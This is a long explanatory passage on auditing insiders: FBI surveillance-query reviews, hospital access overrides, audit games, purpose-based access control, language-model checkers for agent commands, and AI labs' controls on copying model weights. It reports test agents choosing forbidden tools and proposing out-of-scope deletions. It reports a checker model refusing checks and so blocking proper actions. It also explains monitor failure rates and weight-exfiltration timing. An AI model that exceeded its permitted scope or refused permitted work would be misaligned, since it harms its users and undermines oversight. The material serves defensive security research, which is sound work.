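Four errors are too few to give a precise rate. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.2 to 2 per cent. The larger set of reviews isn't a random sample of the whole FBI, despite its apparent precision, because it covered only some offices, for 60 to 90 days each.

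Its errors were also clustered. One user made 43 of the 149, all while searching for junk mail to mark as read. These searches broke the rule that a search must aim to find foreign intelligence, although the court approved an exception for such searches in September 2024. Another 64 were searches for Americans that staff had wrongly labelled as foreign, and the remaining 42 included typing errors and misjudgements of the legal standard.

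Including the two mislabelled searches from the random sample, reviewers found 66 searches for Americans that had escaped full review, or 0.6 per cent of the searches labelled foreign that they read. At that rate, every 100,000 searches labelled foreign would include about 600 searches for Americans. But one user, who was relying on outdated guidance, made 37 of the 66. Without that user the rate would have been less than half as high, so reviewing different offices could easily have produced a different figure.

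When errors cluster in one person's searches, the overall error rate is harder to estimate, but a careless or dishonest person is easier to find. If reviewers had read one search in 20, they would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of that user's 37 mislabelled searches, and could then have read the others. Reviewers who find a bad search therefore have good reason to read more of the same person's searches.

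In 57 of the 64 mislabelled searches from the office reviews, the user had not obtained the approval that the law requires for an American. Two of the 64 were also sensitive searches that lacked the special approval they should have had.

The division planned to visit the four largest field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, though it has since said that staffing may change this schedule. If a visit covers 90 days of searches, it examines about an eighth of the period between visits at a large office, and a smaller share elsewhere. There is therefore a good chance that nobody will read a search in which an agent labels an American as foreign. The agent can't easily time the search to avoid review, though, because reviewers look back at searches already made.

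Full review does not guarantee full detection either, because it sets f to 1 but leaves s unknown. The inspector general's office relied on the division's judgements without reassessing individual searches.

### Who reads the log

Until at least April 2025, the National Security Division, which is outside the FBI, and the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing both read every search labelled American. The auditing office, which the FBI set up in 2020, checked the searches against internal policies as well as the law.

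Two teams that review the logs independently could estimate how many improper searches they both missed. Suppose one team finds 40, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50, which suggests that it finds about 40 per cent of all improper searches. If its 40 finds are about 40 per cent of the total, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 70, so they probably missed about 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some lies are good enough to fool both teams.

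The inspector general considered comparing the two sets of results but decided it wasn't practical. The teams had different aims and influenced each other's findings, and the FBI's auditors kept their results in a spreadsheet they constantly updated instead of issuing final reports. This was a missed opportunity, since each team could have recorded its own verdict before seeing the other's.

The measured compliance rate also depends on the auditors' skill. In an early audit, the FBI's office judged that 82 per cent of a sample of 2,159 searches met the legal standard. In a second audit, it judged that 96 per cent of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022 did. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, and the FBI had changed its systems between the audits. But National Security Division staff said the auditors had also become better at applying the standard, so some of the apparent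 improvement may have come from better auditing rather than from agents running more compliant searches.

The unit responsible for these audits had three employees and three contractors, whose contract was due to end in 2026. More than a dozen positions were vacant, and a hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped the unit from filling some of them. The unit had no lawyer of its own, and National Security Division witnesses thought it didn't yet have the expertise to decide alone what the government must report to the court.

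The office was also losing rank. The FBI had created it under an assistant director, as the attorney general had instructed, but in March 2025 the bureau told staff that it would move the office into its Inspection Division and eliminate the post. The assistant director resigned the following month. A section chief can still lead a good audit team, but has less standing than an assistant director to give senior officials unwelcome findings.

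The National Security Division is more independent, but it has no access to the search system, so it relies on logs the FBI produces and on FBI staff's answers to its questions. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the audit still depends on the FBI logging its searches properly and handing over the records. The unrecorded searches that staff made with the filter tool support his objection. He also distrusted the arrangement because the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the department is in effect policing itself.

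A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act*, would have required the FBI to send its written reasons for searches on Americans each month to a civil liberties officer outside the bureau. The House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal of Section 702 that included a new requirement for written statements, ABC News reported in *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). Section 702 lapsed in June without that renewal. The civil liberties officer would have been an independent reader, but would have received only the reasons that FBI staff had entered, and so nothing about an American whom someone had labelled as foreign.

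A second team also interrupts staff more often, which some FBI witnesses called "audit fatigue", so the National Security Division had begun to check the internal auditors' worksheet before contacting anyone. The inspector general suggested that the FBI's auditors sample the searches instead, or look at matters the division did not cover. This would save effort, but nobody could then compare two independent verdicts on the same searches unless the auditors kept a small overlapping sample.

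### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Many hospitals give staff an emergency override, often called "breaking the glass", which opens patient records they could not normally see. Hospitals can't ask a lawyer to approve each access, because patients arrive unconscious or change wards in the night, and staff cover for each other.

An override helps reviewers as long as people seldom use it, because it singles out a few unusual accesses. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the reasons staff had entered were so uninformative.

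Routine use of the override makes a review less likely to include misuse. Suppose 8 improper accesses all use the override, and reviewers can read 500 cases. If staff use the override 2,000 times, the formula gives a 90 per cent chance, as before, that the reviewed cases include at least one improper access. If routine use raises the total to 20,000, the chance falls to 18 per cent with the same amount of misuse and number of reviews.

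Overrides become routine when the ordinary rules don't match the work. Nurses who have to override the rules for every patient transferred from another ward will soon do it without thinking. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian university thesis, simulated an imaginary large hospital that granted access by role. It concluded that auditing every override was unfeasible and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large task. The thesis expected an improvement if access depended instead on decisions about each patient's care, partly because staff would spend less time unblocking records they needed for everyday work.

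Emergency batch searches stayed rare at the FBI. Between March 2022 and May 2025, its staff ran 243 batches with approval and three in emergencies without it. The FBI's work is more predictable than a hospital's, and its staff knew that somebody would read every batch.

The number of overrides is therefore worth tracking in itself. If it keeps rising, the organisation should find out which ordinary tasks are causing the increase and change the rules for those tasks. Otherwise, the overrides will stop being a useful group for reviewers to sample.

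### Explaining an access from other records

A hospital's other records can often show why somebody opened a file. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) uses those records to reduce the number of accesses a person has to review. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he looked at her record. He doesn't have to spend time typing a reason, and he can't justify the access by typing a false one.

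Their software looks for a path through the database from the patient to the employee. One path might go from Alice to her appointment to Dr Dave. Another might go from Bob to his appointment with Dr Mike, then to the paediatrics department, and then to Dr Dave, who also works there. The general form of such a path is a template, and one template can explain thousands of accesses. The software finds templates by searching for paths that explain many entries in the log, and an administrator can then check the list. The software also infers which people work together, since the database often doesn't record this.

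The templates explained more than 94 per cent of the accesses in a log of over 4.5 million from the University of Michigan Health System. If 6 per cent of a week's 4 million accesses remain unexplained, reviewers still have 240,000 to check. Most of those are probably proper accesses whose reason is missing from the database.

An access that a template explains can still be improper. The department template would clear a doctor who was snooping on a neighbour if the neighbour had an appointment with one of the doctor's colleagues. Another template explains an access if the same employee had opened the same record before. This is sensible for a doctor following a patient's progress, but it also explains every access a snooper makes to a record after the first. An auditor who uses such a template should at least examine first accesses separately.

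*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes later work, from 2014, that predicted which patients an employee would normally see from the behaviour of similar employees, and looked for departures from the pattern. The review found three main gaps in the early research: the logs contained too little context, most projects covered a single hospital or provider, and there were no validated measures of success. The third gap is serious because a system can explain or flag many accesses without anyone knowing how much misuse it missed.

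### A warning the same night

Detecting misuse is useful only if it has some consequence. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested a very mild one, a warning email, at a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system identified 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night it identified them, and did not email the other 225. The email said that the centre had noticed the access, knew of no work-related reason for it, and regarded unauthorised access as a violation of privacy.

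During the trial, 4 of the employees who received a warning email (2 per cent) made another improper access, compared with 90 of those who received none (40 per cent). Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses in total. The centre punished nobody until the trial was over, so the difference came from the email and whatever the employees feared would follow it.

The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also reports, without explaining the contradiction, that the centre "randomly selected" the people it warned. Its description of the statistical test refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from another study. One of its three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The result still has some value, because the reported figures agree with each other and the gap between 2 and 40 per cent is hard to attribute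 to chance, but it would be good for another hospital to repeat the trial.

In 313 of the 326 repeat accesses without a warning, the employee went back to the same patient. That looks more like curiosity or worry about someone they knew than an attempt to steal records in bulk. These accesses also show a weakness in the repeat-visit template, which would have explained all 313.

A warning email sent promptly probably works well on people who thought nobody was checking or didn't think what they were doing was serious, but it can't undo the first access. The trial also counted only the misuse that the monitoring system detected, so an employee who responded to the warning by asking a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success.

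### Insiders who know the odds

A determined insider will look for the accesses that nobody checks, but the calculations so far treat misuse as fixed. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this behaviour as a game between an auditor and an employee. The auditor first chooses a level of punishment and the probability of inspecting each target, such as a patient's record. The employee learns these choices and attacks whichever target offers the best return.

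If the auditor inspects a target with probability p and the punishment is x, the employee's expected return from attacking it is:

p(A − x) + (1 − p)U

Here U is what the employee gains if nobody inspects the target, and A is what he gains, before punishment, if somebody does. The auditor wants to limit the damage, but the threat of punishment also harms the auditor, even if nobody offends, and more severe punishment does more harm. Blocki and colleagues were thinking of a fearful workplace where people get less done. The FBI agents who joked about "FISA jail" and may have stopped running useful searches are a fair example.

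A small example shows how the auditor in this game divides his effort. Suppose an employee could misuse one of two systems, gaining 8 from the first or 2 from the second. If he is caught, he gains nothing and suffers a punishment worth 10. To make misuse unprofitable, the chance of catching him must be at least 8/18, or 44 per cent, on the first system and 2/12, or 17 per cent, on the second. These add up to 61 per cent, so an auditor who can inspect only one system at a time can deter him from misusing either by choosing which to inspect at random, with at least these odds for each.

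With a punishment worth only 2, the required chances are 80 and 50 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so one auditor can no longer protect both systems. Poor reviewing can cause the same problem. Blocki and colleagues assume that an inspection always reveals an attack. If the auditor recognises only half of the misuse, the original 44 and 17 per cent rise to 89 and 33, which also total more than 100.

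Finding the best inspection probabilities is a routine calculation if the punishment is fixed. Choosing the punishment as well is harder, because the formula multiplies it by the probabilities, and standard methods can settle on a poor answer. The main result of *Audit Games* is an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best answer in a reasonable time. The auditor can publish the probabilities without making the audits less effective, since the calculation already assumes that the employee knows them, but the employee must not know which target the auditor will inspect next.

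The basic model has a single inspection to allocate. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) called it "too restricted to inform real-world audit strategies" and added several auditors, each of whom can inspect only certain cases. This is closer to an AI company, where a biologist may be unable to judge whether a cybersecurity session was proper. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considered one organisation auditing many people at once. All of these models need figures for what each kind of misuse is worth to the insider, and an organisation can only guess at them. Their general advice, which doesn't depend on exact figures, is to inspect valuable targets more often and to give every target worth attacking some chance of inspection.

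That advice is hard to follow when the low-risk group is huge. In the earlier example, the company used all 500 reviews on its 2,000 high-risk sessions. An insider who knew this would move all ten of his improper sessions into the other 98,000, where nobody would read them. Even with perfect reviewers, moving 100 of the reviews there would give the company only about a 1 per cent chance of catching him, and would reduce its chance of catching an insider with eight improper sessions in the high-risk group from 90 per cent to 83 per cent.

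Reviewing a small share of the low-risk sessions therefore does little to deter misuse. It is mainly useful for checking whether sessions are sorted correctly. In its random sample, for example, the Justice Department found two searches for Americans among 498 labelled foreign. Most of the protection has to come from the sorting itself, which works only if an insider can't get what he wants from a low-risk session. The FBI's sorting is weak because the person running the search chooses the label. A company could instead sort sessions by something the user doesn't control, such as which model answered or whether its safeguards were on.

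## Can software check what an access is for?

Software can record which model answered a prompt, but it can't observe why the researcher sent it. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly to protect customers' and patients' records. In the simplest systems, the user declares a purpose and the software checks it against a list.

### Purpose trees

*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. An AI company's tree might start with "any use", which divides into "research" and "commercial use". Research could then divide into "cyber evaluation" and "refusal research" (the study of when models decline requests), and commercial use could include "product demonstration".

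Each item that the system protects, here a model, has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. The user declares a purpose p with each request, and the system grants the request only if:

p ∈ A↓ and p ∉ P↕

Here A↓ is the allowed purposes plus everything below them, and P↕ is the prohibited purposes plus everything below and above them.

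Suppose the company has an unrestricted model that is very good at hacking. The company allows research with this model but prohibits using it for refusal research, which can be done with a weaker model.

| Declared purpose | In A↓? | In P↕? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation | Yes | No | Granted |
| Refusal research | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Research | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Product demonstration | No | No | Refused |

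The system refuses the purpose "research" because it includes refusal research, which is prohibited. If prohibitions didn't also cover broader purposes, a refusal researcher could get access to the model by declaring "research" instead.

The system also checks whether the user may declare that purpose, which depends on the user's role and sometimes on other conditions. In an example from Byun and colleagues, only marketing staff who handle service updates can declare that purpose, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. An AI company could similarly let a researcher declare "cyber evaluation" only while she is assigned to one.

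Neither check compares the declared purpose with what the user does. The researcher who sells Friday's browser attack has the same role and assignment as she had on Tuesday, so the system will grant her request if she declares "cyber evaluation" again. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) says the underlying problem is that such systems usually treat a purpose as a label with no defined meaning.

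### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person does it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds.

They tested this against ordinary usage by asking people about a hospital worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. Of the 187 people whose answers they counted, 95 per cent said the worker had obeyed the rule when the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, and 71 per cent said the worker had broken it when the worker planned only to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed.

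An auditor can't see a plan, so the method compares the log with the plans that somebody pursuing the declared purpose would choose. The auditor first describes the work as a set of situations, the actions possible in each, and the probability of each outcome. A score r(s, a) measures how well action a serves the purpose in situation s. The best plan is the one with the highest expected value of:

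r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. The auditor then works out every sequence of actions that a best plan could produce, leaving out plans with unnecessary steps. If the logged sequence isn't among them, it is inconsistent with the declared purpose.

Tschantz and colleagues apply this to a physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He may send hospital records there only for treatment. Nine times in ten he can diagnose directly from the X-ray, and otherwise he needs the practice's analysis. A diagnosis scores 12 and sending the record scores nothing. If γ is 0.9 and he can diagnose directly, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, while sending the record first makes it worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. A log that shows him sending such an X-ray is therefore inconsistent with the purpose of treatment, assuming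 that a second opinion would not improve the diagnosis.

If the X-ray is unclear, the best plan for treatment is to send it. A physician who only wanted his practice to earn the fee would send it too, so the log is consistent with treatment but doesn't prove it. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They add that the same plan could be best for either motive, but this doesn't hold in their model, where a physician who cared only about profit would also send the clear X-rays. A log of many patients could expose a greedy physician, unless he sent only the unclear ones.

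An honest researcher would request an attack, run it on the test copy of the browser and record the result. If Friday's log contains a request but no test, the request did nothing for the evaluation and contradicts her declared purpose. The auditor needs the test machine's log as well as the model's to discover this. But the researcher could also run Friday's attack on the test copy, record the result and then sell the attack. Her log would look like that of an honest researcher repeating a test.

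The method also needs somebody to describe the work in advance and score every step. This may be possible for a routine medical procedure, but a researcher exploring a new model often doesn't know which prompt will work. The method assumes that honest people choose the best plan, so an honest researcher who takes an unnecessary step could look dishonest. When the description covered 16,250 situations, a single audit took 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time, and the number of situations grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed.

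Software that checks purpose may be more useful for writing rules than for judging people. Tschantz and colleagues used simulations to work out when physicians should be able to read records in a regional network. If a physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient, reading that patient's record was justified only if it would improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. An administrator could turn this into a simple rule that physicians may open a record only if they are likely to see the patient.

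### The FBI's Query Assistant

The FBI's Query Assistant, which the bureau's internal auditors planned to launch in August 2025, is less ambitious. It checks a proposed search of Section 702 material before anyone runs it. The user fills in fields for the search's design, label, purpose and justification. The tool then rates the search as low, medium or high risk, gives reasons the search might break the rules, and links to the relevant guidance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General saw a demonstration of the tool.

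Part of this rating comes from facts that the tool can check. It recognises American phone numbers, addresses and Social Security numbers, so it can flag any that a user has labelled as foreign. It also compares the proposal with descriptions of past noncompliant queries. These checks should help with honest mistakes. But the tool is separate from the search system, so a user who deliberately mislabels a search can avoid it unless the FBI makes it compulsory.

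One witness doubted the accuracy of the scores and worried that users would defer to them. An agent might abandon a proper search because the tool scored it as high-risk, when the agent should improve the justification or ask a lawyer. Several witnesses thought making the tool compulsory would discourage searches even further. Users could also treat a low score as permission, and a dishonest user could keep rewording a false justification until the score fell.

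The developers were also considering machine learning to help users write their justifications. This would save time, but users might think less about whether a search was justified. The inspector general finished the review before anyone could measure the tool's effect.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a prompt and a description of the task together and judge whether they match. The closest tests of this involve AI agents, which carry out a task by issuing a series of commands. In these tests, one model checks whether an agent's next command fits the task a person set. A company could check its researchers' prompts in much the same way.

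*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hacking tasks designed to tempt agents into breaking the stated limits, for example by touching a computer they had been told to leave alone. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, labelled 4,897 commands and found that 7.7 per cent were out of bounds. Eight language models then judged the same commands. When they saw only a general policy, seven of the eight caught less than 5 per cent of the violations. When they also saw the user's request, they caught between 60 and 94 per cent.

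Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94 per cent of the violations, but only 39 per cent of the commands it flagged were violations. It wrongly flagged about one proper command in eight, which would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms at a company where misuse is rare. GLM-5.2 had the best overall balance, catching 86 per cent of the violations, and 53 per cent of its flags were correct. The human experts disagreed with each other on 12 per cent of the commands.

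Many errors come from vague instructions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic permission checkers in three commercial coding agents. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that nobody had given them.

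Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Violations missed, before and after | Proper actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

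Replacing the checker with a stronger model was much less useful. Two of the products missed at least as many violations as before. The third missed fewer only because the new model refused to complete the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. As a result, it also blocked many more proper actions.

Some of the remaining errors involved commands that identified a job only by its number, so the checker couldn't tell whose job it was without seeing the results of earlier commands. A checker that reads "evaluation 417" would similarly need to open the file on that evaluation. Codex's checker also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it rated the likely damage as small or reversible. A company that wants purpose to be binding should not let a low risk rating override purpose.

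Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules also helps. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found that they raised one model's detection rate from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent and cut needless interruptions from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent of proper actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, and the actions were synthetic. Yang and colleagues took the rules they added from the test's answer key, so those rules were more complete than most researchers' descriptions of their own work would be.

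Software may still be better than people at checking a long series of requests. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw. In an Anthropic test described by Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the company's automatic checker stopped 937. People stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, but people plausibly do get tired of clicking "approve". A manager asked to approve every prompt in a long evaluation would probably soon stop reading them. It would be better for the manager to approve the task once and for software to compare the prompts with it.

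Security staff are especially hard to check because their ordinary work looks like an attack. *ADR* (2026) reports on a system that monitored AI agents inside a company. Human analysts judged 49 per cent of its alerts to be false. Another 17 per cent were correct, but the activity was not malicious and came mainly from the company's own security testers. A checker with access to the testers' assignments might have dismissed many of the alerts about their work.

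Neither Caldwell and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested anyone trying to deceive the checker. A checker could probably catch a researcher who asked about viruses during a browser evaluation, but it would not catch the researcher who sells Friday's attack, because both her prompts fit the assigned task. If she writes the task description, she can make it broad enough to cover whatever she wants, so someone else should approve it before she starts.

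### Limits that do not depend on intent

Software can enforce some limits without judging anyone's purpose. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares two ways to keep AI agents from using forbidden tools. Agents given a written list of permitted tools still chose forbidden ones in 4 to 37 per cent of adversarial tests, depending on the model. When software hid the forbidden tools, the agents could not choose them. A company can similarly build limits into the access it gives its staff.

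The simplest check is an expiry date. If the browser evaluation ends on 30 June, so does the researcher's access, unless someone confirms the work is continuing. Organisations often forget to remove people's access, and with an expiry date the company doesn't have to remember to do it.

A volume cap limits the number of prompts or the amount of text the model produces. If an evaluation needs about 300 prompts, a cap of 400 leaves some room for mistakes. It also prevents the evaluator from using the model to attack thousands of targets, but it does little to prevent the sale of a single attack.

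The company can restrict a researcher to a named dataset, such as 200 approved test problems. The software sends the model only those problems, and she has to request anything else separately. If the problems involve only browser flaws that the browser's maker has already fixed, a stolen answer is worth much less. Exploratory research is harder to restrict this way because the researcher has to write new prompts as she learns.

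The company can also remove only the safeguard that blocks the task. A researcher testing browser attacks needs a model that will write them, but she doesn't need its help with a biological virus. Filters outside the model are easy to switch off one subject at a time. Trained refusals are harder to separate by subject, and a helpful-only model has none. The company can still run such a model behind its biology and chemistry filters and turn off only the cybersecurity filter.

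These limits work only if every route to the model goes through them. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents make it harder, because one action can affect several tools, other agents and outside services. A cap that counts only the prompts a researcher types would miss the thousands her agent could send for her.

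## Controlling staff access to model weights

A cap on prompts doesn't help if a researcher can copy the model and run it somewhere else. To prevent that, a company first has to know where its weights are, and a large model is usually stored in several places. During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of processors. Software regularly saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Evaluators load a copy onto separate research machines. Serving customers takes many more copies, because every group of machines that answers prompts needs the whole model in memory. Some of those machines belong to other companies. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

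Most staff can do their jobs without being able to copy the file.

| Job | What the person needs to do | Possible without being able to copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator or security tester | Send prompts and read answers | Yes |
| Engineer who runs the service | Start and stop the software that loads the model | Yes |
| Researcher who trains the model further | Send in examples and adjust the weights | Usually, through a restricted program |
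| Researcher who studies the model's workings | Run new code on the weights | Only with limits on what the code can send out |
| Engineer who sets up a new data centre | Move a complete copy | No |

### RAND's five levels

Current practice draws heavily on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024). The report, based largely on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on outdated software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND asked the experts how feasible each method would be for five grades of attacker, then described a security level to match each grade.

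| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a rule for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for those who need it, with a log |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The whole development team may have access, but a log records every use |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Nobody can read the weights directly, and at most 20 people can make copies |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
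| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everyone works under supervision |

Developers had already begun promising to match their security to each model's danger, but had not worked out the measures in detail. RAND gave them a common scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies.

Level 2 is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Researchers may copy the weights to another server if the same rules apply to the copy. At level 3 they can't, and the company keeps the weights in a few central places. RAND suggests three ways for people to keep working under this restriction.

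One way to control access to the weights is to offer staff only a few functions that the security team has checked. A researcher who is training the model further could send in an example, receive the model's final outputs, work out how the outputs should change and send in the correction, without seeing the weights. Checking the functions is harder than it sounds, because even one that returns a single weight on request will reveal every weight to someone who calls it often enough.

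Another way to protect the weights is to let researchers run any code they like on a protected server but limit how much data can come out. If that limit is too restrictive, they can work in a room with no network connections, where guards make sure no electronic devices enter or leave. People can still carry out what they remember or write down, but that is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of numbers in the file.

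RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people access the protected server, 50 enter the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Their permissions would expire unless renewed. Some experts said that weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The rules would also disrupt a lot of research, because popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives the user the full weights.

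Level 3 also includes an insider-threat programme. The company checks every employee's background and screens people with access to the weights every six months. It trains staff to report suspicious behaviour, since one Defense Department study found that somebody had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of convictions for data theft by employees. Outside testers receive an employee's login and try to steal the weights. The company can also plant a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, although many of the experts thought this was ineffective.

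### Approving a copy

Suppose an engineer needs access to a model's weights to install it in a new data centre. Under an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), she would request temporary access, write a justification and use a hardware key to prove that the request doesn't come from someone who has only stolen her password. Another employee would have to approve it. The system would then give her only the permissions the job requires, for a limited time.

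RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve any complete copy of the weights. They would approve a set number of copies, all inside the company's access controls, and the system would record each one.

Further controls limit what an engineer can do once she has approval. Anthropic blocks people from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, so even if she has permission to copy a model, she shouldn't be able to send it to a private account. Staff with privileged cloud access have to prove their identity again every hour, and the systems accept logins only from devices the company manages.

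An employee who can't get approval might try to change the software that requires it. RAND therefore applies the two-person rule to code as well. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, with no "force submit" button or other way to bypass them. At level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change on one and approve it on the other while everyone was asleep.

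The two-person rule can't stop two authorised people who agree to steal the model together, but authorising fewer people leaves fewer pairs who could do so. If any authorised person can approve a request from any other, cutting their number from 100 to 20 reduces the possible pairs by 96 per cent, from 4,950 to 190.

A more ordinary failure is that an approver trusts a colleague and approves the request without checking it. If the request is to copy weights to a new data centre, a careful approver can check whether the data centre exists, whether it is due to run this model and how many copies it needs. Anthropic confirmed in February 2026 that a second employee must approve requests for weights, but did not report how many requests approvers refuse, so outsiders can't tell how carefully they check.

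### How long a theft would take

The time needed to take a file out is its size divided by the permitted rate. Leading models already took up about a terabyte or more in 2024. A terabyte is a million million bytes, and at RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years

A thief may not need the whole file, though. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a copy with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size and still works fairly well. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of them might be dangerous enough for a thief's purposes. RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy could be a tenth of the file's size or less. In 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older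 model.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1-terabyte file | 100-gigabyte version |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 5% of the full file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the full file a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month each, 50 researchers | 20 months | 2 months |

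The last row shows a problem with RAND's figures. RAND suggests keeping the total outflow below 1 per cent of the weights a year, but also suggests that about 50 researchers could each have a monthly quota of a gigabyte. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte file. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one intruder might take over many of their accounts, so the company should cap the total for the whole group as well as for each person. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on the entire server would keep the group's total below 300 megabytes a month.

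Limits on outgoing data work much less well for a model that serves customers. At level 4, RAND would use hardware to limit all traffic leaving the protected machines to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1,600 bytes, or fewer than 300 words, a second. This would be enough for a small research group but not for a commercial service. The company could divide the service among many separately protected groups of machines, but an attacker who broke into several could then take a different piece of the model from each. For public services, restricting the kind of data that can leave, such as to text only, probably matters more than restricting the amount.

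RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt it. Anthropic uses such limits, at a rate it doesn't publish, and says only that they make large thefts slower and easier to detect.

### Which insiders the developers claim to stop

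Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which each company should specify which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. Their public statements on this differ a good deal.

Anthropic is the most exact about which insiders its security is meant to stop, and its aim has become less ambitious. Its third AI Safety Level, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that could give meaningful help with, for example, biological weapons. At first, the company excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 was meant to stop. In May 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied ASL-3 to.

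In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them, regardless of their technical skill. This definition covers almost everyone whose requests the two-person rule is supposed to check. Anthropic applies the rule to these insiders but doesn't claim that its security as a whole would stop them, so it promises less on this point than RAND's third level requires.

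A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the company's next report made the same exclusion and stated that no leading developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers. The report listed ten controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of them without saying which six. Anthropic has a fair security reason to hide gaps in its defences, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how much the two-person rule covers.

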